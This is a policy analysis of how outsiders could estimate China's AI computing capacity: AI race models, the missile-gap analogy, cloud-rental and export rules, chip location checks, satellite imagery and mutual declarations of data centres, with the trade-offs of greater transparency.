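Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

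With *n* teams, the level of safety that each chooses depends on what they know, up to a maximum of 1:

nobody knows any team's capability: s = μ ÷ (n × e)

each team knows only its own: s = c ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × e)

everyone knows everything: the leader's s = its lead over the second team ÷ e

More teams and more enmity make all the teams less careful, or leave them no safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also conclude that information increases the danger. A team that doesn't know its own position gains only a little from cutting safety. A leader who knows that a rival is just behind has to cut safety almost to zero to stay ahead. Applying the formulas to two teams gives these average risks of disaster:

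| | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (e = 1), μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5), μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But in the second row, the risk is lower when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. The comparison between those last two cases is more relevant, because real companies and governments know a good deal about their own capability, and its result differs between the rows.

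In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examine the same question for rival states and conclude that the effect of information depends on the conditions of the race. This conflicts with the earlier paper's general conclusion more than with its equations, in which public information is dangerous when the race is close and reassuring when it isn't. At full enmity, the risk of disaster is 90 per cent with a lead of 0.1 and zero with a lead of 1 or more.

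If compute were a good measure of capability, better data on China would probably reassure American developers, since the best estimates show a large American lead. The same data might make Chinese developers more willing to take risks, although in the model a team that is too far behind can't win by taking them.

"Racing to the Precipice", by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models an AI race with one winner, in which each team's capability is fixed and whatever the teams know is true. The last assumption fits China's data centres badly, because the usual problem is a confident belief in a wrong number. Suppose the leader's true lead is 1, but it infers from a list of announced projects that its lead is only 0.1. If it follows the model's formula, it will accept a 90 per cent risk of disaster to win a race it could have won safely. This example, which goes beyond the paper's analysis, shows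 why false information can be worse than none.

### The missile gap

Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* (2022) compares present fears about AI with the "missile gap", the American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union had many more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. In 1961 the head of the US Strategic Air Command thought the Soviets might have 1,000 intercontinental missiles. That September, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence lowered its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. According to Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the time, the true number was four, and the United States had about 40.

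The US Air Force had an interest in the high estimate of Soviet missiles because it wanted more missiles of its own, much as Nvidia, Huawei and supporters of export controls have interests in their estimates of China's AI compute. But the high missile estimate was 250 times the real number, while estimates of China's AI compute relative to America's differ by a factor of four. Photographs of missiles were also easier to interpret than photographs of data centres.

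The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that a rival's secrecy hides strength. It can't show that China's secrecy hides weakness.

### From civilian data centres to military AI

Almost all the public evidence on China's data centres concerns civilian sites, so claims about military AI require an extra inference. Hanso's study argues that Eastern Data, Western Compute, the programme of data centre hubs, could help China's armed forces develop AI and use it in battle. The evidence for this is weaker than some of the study's wording suggests.

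In the main text, Hanso writes that AI increasingly supports complex military operations and that the programme's compute "might be used" for these, among other tasks. But according to a highlighted quotation on the same page, the infrastructure already "enables complex joint operations on the battlefield". Another highlighted line asserts that whoever has stronger compute will have the advantage in "intelligent warfare", which the text presents only as an opinion that Hanso attributes to Chinese military writers. Someone who skimmed the study would take both claims as fact, though it establishes neither.

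Hanso's main argument about the sites is that at least six of 25 companies investing in the programme have military ties. The six are Huawei, the three state telecom carriers, the facial recognition company CloudWalk and the supercomputer maker Sugon. Hanso's table of investors also includes Amazon's cloud business, several banks and the appliance maker Midea. Hanso concludes that the data centres are "highly likely" to have both civilian and military uses. The ties come from a US Defense Department list of Chinese military companies, which is evidence about the companies, not particular buildings. A carrier that serves the armed forces may do so from any of its sites, or from separate ones.

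The conclusion may still be true in a weak sense, since nearly any data centre could run military software. Hanso has better evidence that the armed forces want AI. About 1.9 per cent of the armed forces' public contracts in 2020 concerned AI or autonomous systems, and more recent procurement records show suppliers adopting DeepSeek's models, though not where the models run.

Military AI models don't need to run in a national hub. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so the whole model fits in the 768 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H20s. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a military unit could run one on a single server in its own building, and no satellite image or national total would reveal it. Serving thousands of users would take more hardware, but still a tiny part of China's stock. ChinaTalk roughly allows 45,000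 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses together, or 2.5 per cent of the 1.8 million it counted inside China.

Civilian capacity is a better guide to training. A country with few large clusters will have trouble developing the most capable general models, so its armed forces will have weaker models to adapt unless they use foreign ones. Civilian capacity also roughly limits what a government could requisition in an emergency. But even an exact count of China's civilian AI chips would leave most questions about its military AI unanswered, including those about military data, secure networks and whether commanders trust the software.

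## What would narrow the information gap?

The largest errors in estimates of China's AI compute come from chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled into the country. The table shows how much ChinaTalk's range for the total would narrow if analysts learned that a given component exactly matched its central estimate.

| Component known exactly | Range for the total (million H100e) |
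|---|---|
| None | 1.8–4.8 |
| Legal imports and Chinese chips | 2.2–4.5 |
| Smuggled chips | 2.0–3.9 |
| Offshore compute | 2.2–4.0 |
| Smuggled chips and offshore compute | 2.4–3.1 |

Offshore compute should be the easier of the two big unknowns to reduce, because every rental has a contract and the cloud company knows how many chips it supplies.

### Asking cloud companies who their customers are

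In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities, as banks must. In April 2026 ChinaTalk was still urging the government to put the rule into effect.

Even a rule covering only data centres in the United States would help. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips goes through such sites. ByteDance accounts for most of that. The group expects ByteDance to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, but its estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000 chips, or 25,000 to 500,000 H100e. That range is two fifths as wide as ChinaTalk's range for all offshore compute.

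The other 87 per cent is in third countries, where American export law long barely covered renting. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. The licensing rule of November 2026 instead regulates the chips that overseas data centres buy. Data centres that serve Chinese companies must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

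The rule's threshold, about 760 H100s, is low enough to catch most large rentals. To stay below it, Chinese companies would have to spread a million H100e over some 1,300 separate data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that sites sharing work over a network count as one. If officials could count everything in third countries exactly, the range for offshore compute would shrink from 0.6–1.8 million H100e to roughly 0.9–1.4 million. The remaining uncertainty would be about compute inside the United States.

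In practice they will learn less. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what people see on shopping sites and social media. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest, and chips used to rank videos could later be used to train a language model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", which is a weak threat to an owner who plans to buy no more American chips. Licence applications are also normally confidential, so the public would learn only what officials chose to release.

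Monthly company reports could be a second, more regular source of data. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file these reports. Officials could use them to keep a running count of chips reaching sites such as Oracle's in Johor, where ByteDance is the customer.

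The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access itself. This would put the controls on a firmer legal footing and might cover data centres in the United States. The bill had passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate by mid-November 2026. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Such reports would add little to a count, because most rentals have been legal and give cloud companies no reason for suspicion.

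All these measures both count and restrict rentals, which makes the count less reliable. A Chinese company that expects officials to refuse a licence has a reason to rent through a middleman with no visible Chinese parent. ChinaTalk argues that the government needs the information even if it doesn't interfere with the rentals. A duty to report rentals, without a licence requirement, would probably produce better figures, but it appeals less to legislators who want to stop the rentals.

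### Locating the chips

For smuggling, the main proposal is to check where exported chips are. The most discussed method measures how long a signal takes to travel from a chip to a trusted server and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometres per millisecond

If a chip meant to be in Singapore answers a server there within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so a fast answer proves that the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has copied the secret key that identifies it. A slow answer may only mean that the network is busy.

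Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a CSET study that compared pings with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips. Only pings and physical inspections met the study's four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In the study's simulations of more than ten million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an older study from the Washington think tank IAPS, also judged a software-only version of the ping method feasible and relatively cheap.

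Location checks would be most useful for estimating how much smuggling goes undetected, the largest source of uncertainty in Epoch AI's range. If known cases brought 200,000 H100e to China, and location data showed that investigators had detected between 20 and 30 per cent of smuggled chips, the total would be between about 670,000 and 1 million. But the data would cover future shipments, and smugglers would change their methods in response. Chips already in China would stay uncounted unless their owners installed the software, which they have strong reasons not to do.

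Physical inspection is slower but needs no new technology, and a small random sample goes a long way:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (share of chips still present)^(number checked)

Nvidia could not find about 37 per cent of Megaspeed's imported chips at the company's sites. If an inspector had picked seven chips at random from the company's records and asked to see each one, the chance of finding at least one missing would have been 96 per cent. If only 10 per cent were missing, the inspector would need to check 29 chips for a 95 per cent chance. The checks must be unannounced, so that the owner has no time to move chips in or out. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on the main bill on the subject, points out that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, which would allow that time.

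The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some such safeguard and let the Commerce Department choose between pings, audits and other methods. The House's annual defence bill included it on 8 December 2026, and Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The version that Rehman quotes gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so useful statistics might not exist until 2028.

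The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the plan's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

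Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or a middleman with ties to China. This is a good argument against using location data to measure offshore compute, but a weaker one against using it to measure smuggling, which only requires knowing whether the chip has left the place it was sold to. Someone would also have to follow up on the alerts, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as extremely short of resources.

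### More satellite images

Satellite images are cheap for the information they provide. Monthly images of ten square kilometres around each of the 52 Chinese sites with more than 10,000 accelerators would cover 6,240 square kilometres a year. At $15 to $300 per square kilometre, they would cost between $94,000 and $1.9 million, though sellers' minimum orders could raise the price. Finding the sites is harder than paying for the images, because the ministry has published only the number of sites.

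More frequent images would date construction more precisely, and thermal images might show how full a building is. Occupancy matters a great deal for a single site such as Huawei's Horinger campus, but whether its working buildings are half full or completely full would change ChinaTalk's national total by less than 2 per cent. Thermal images could also mislead, because cooling towers carry off much of the heat as water vapour, so the roof may look cooler than the power use suggests.

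Images help even less with the two biggest unknowns, which are computing power rented abroad and smuggled servers. A photograph of a data centre in Johor shows roughly how much power it can use, which limits how much a Chinese tenant could be renting there, but it doesn't show who the tenant is. Smuggled servers can't be seen from above once they are indoors.

### Paying people to read Chinese sources

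Skilled readers of Chinese documents could help outsiders detect smuggling and identify who owns sites. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for C4ADS, combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick studied what AI technology the Chinese armed forces want, using the forces' procurement documents. Employing ten such analysts full-time might cost one or two million dollars a year.

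A second team working independently would also give a better idea of what everyone is missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same formula works for data centres:

estimated total = (sites on list A × sites on list B) ÷ sites on both lists

If one team found 200 large sites, another found 150, and 60 were on both lists, the first team would have found 40 per cent of the second team's sites. If it had also found about 40 per cent of all large sites, the true total would be about 500. This estimate would be too low if both teams missed sites belonging to the same secretive owners, but unlike the earlier coverage estimates, it wouldn't depend on IDC. The teams would need names to match the entries on their lists, and Epoch AI withholds names in its older list of Chinese systems.

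In August 2026 two American senators introduced four bills whose aims include tracking China's AI capabilities, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). The bills may lead to some public funding for this tracking.

### Declarations by agreement

Two governments could also agree to declare their AI data centres to each other. Each would list those above a certain size, with their locations, power and number of chips, and the other would check the list. The ministry in Beijing evidently has much of this information already, since it has counted 52 sites with more than 10,000 accelerators each. If the chips at those sites were all Ascend 910Cs, they would provide at least 400,000 H100e, or 18 per cent of the official total for June 2026.

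The Federation of American Scientists study treats satellite images as one of several methods for checking future AI agreements. From images alone, the other side could confirm that a declared site exists, follow its construction and estimate its power, usually to within a factor of about 1.4. Inspectors would have to enter the building to confirm the number and type of chips, and the random sampling that works for exported chips would work there too. To find out what the computers were doing, inspectors would also need access to records of the work itself, which companies and armed forces guard most closely.

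Inspectors can check only the sites they know about, so a false declaration would most likely leave a site out altogether. An agreement would also not cover the two biggest unknowns, rented chips and smuggled chips, unless the two sides specifically included them. The rented chips are in other countries, and Beijing is unlikely to list chips whose import broke American law.

If the United States and China exchanged lists of data centres, Washington would learn more than Beijing, because researchers can already read permits and filings for many large American sites. China might want something else in return, such as looser export controls.

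### Could a very large data centre stay hidden?

The value of a declaration depends on whether a government could cheat. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it argued that large AI data centres are discoverable because it is "hard to hide the massive chillers" that keep the equipment from overheating. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and removing one gigawatt of heat by evaporation takes around 35,000 tonnes of water a day. Construction is also slow compared with how often satellites pass over. Epoch AI's sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the first work to one gigawatt of total power, and the Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most places about every five days.

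Doubters reply that cooling equipment is not always visible. The Federation of American Scientists notes that water-cooled chillers are generally indoors, and that smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings or city centres. An owner could also build beside a factory or power station whose cooling towers would draw an analyst's attention, so that the analyst would see the data centre but not recognise it.

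Another way to hide a large data centre's capacity is to split it among many small sites. Matching the 1.1 million H100e of Colossus 2 with Ascend 910Cs would take about 143 sites of 10,000 chips, each site drawing some 12 megawatts. These sites could serve users almost as well as one big site, but training a single model across them would be much harder because the chips would have to exchange results over long-distance links. Each extra site would also involve more builders, electricity contracts and deliveries that someone might notice.

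The two sides are therefore mostly talking about data centres of different sizes. A government with its own satellites would very probably find a one-gigawatt campus but would probably miss a 12-megawatt hall. There is little evidence about sizes in between, because nobody has published a test in which analysts searched a large area for data centres whose locations they didn't know.

### What transparency costs

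Publishing a finding can destroy its source. Chinese websites have changed or disappeared after foreign researchers cited them. American officials face the same problem. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US officials had hidden location trackers in some chip shipments, and anyone who read the report then knew to look for them. Researchers can protect their sources by publishing only totals and sharing the details with people they trust. Since nobody else can then check the work for mistakes, this works best when at least two rival groups see the full data.

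Companies complain about the burden of reporting on customers. The November rule requires cloud companies to trace who ultimately owns each customer and work out which of their sites count as linked. But a high enough threshold exempts nearly all customers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, or $80,000 per chip. At that price, a contract at the rule's threshold would cost about $27 million, far more than a small business or an individual would spend.

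Privacy is harder to protect. A report listing only the customer's name, the type of chip and the quantity would be enough to measure offshore compute without revealing anyone's data. But it would not distinguish a company training a language model from one recommending videos. ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's American business, and Rogelberg notes that some of its American rentals may not serve Chinese AI developers. To tell the difference, officials would have to look at what customers compute. On chip location, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that pings protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. A ping reveals much less than a customer's files would, but a foreign buyer may still dislike owning equipment that reports to an American server.

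Better data could also intensify the rivalry between America and China, as some models of AI races predict when the contest is close. The usual reply is that governments act on estimates anyway, and a wrong one can be more dangerous than a right one. That reply is stronger for mutual declarations, which inform both countries, than for American reporting rules, which inform only America and help it to cut China off. Chinese companies already seem to respond to American scrutiny by going elsewhere, and each move forces analysts to start counting again in a new place. Carnegie suggests that these companies prefer to rent in third countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily within America. Konstantin Pilz, a co-author of the Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimate, told Rogelberg that the new licences would probably push smugglers towards Japan, Taiwan and Europe.
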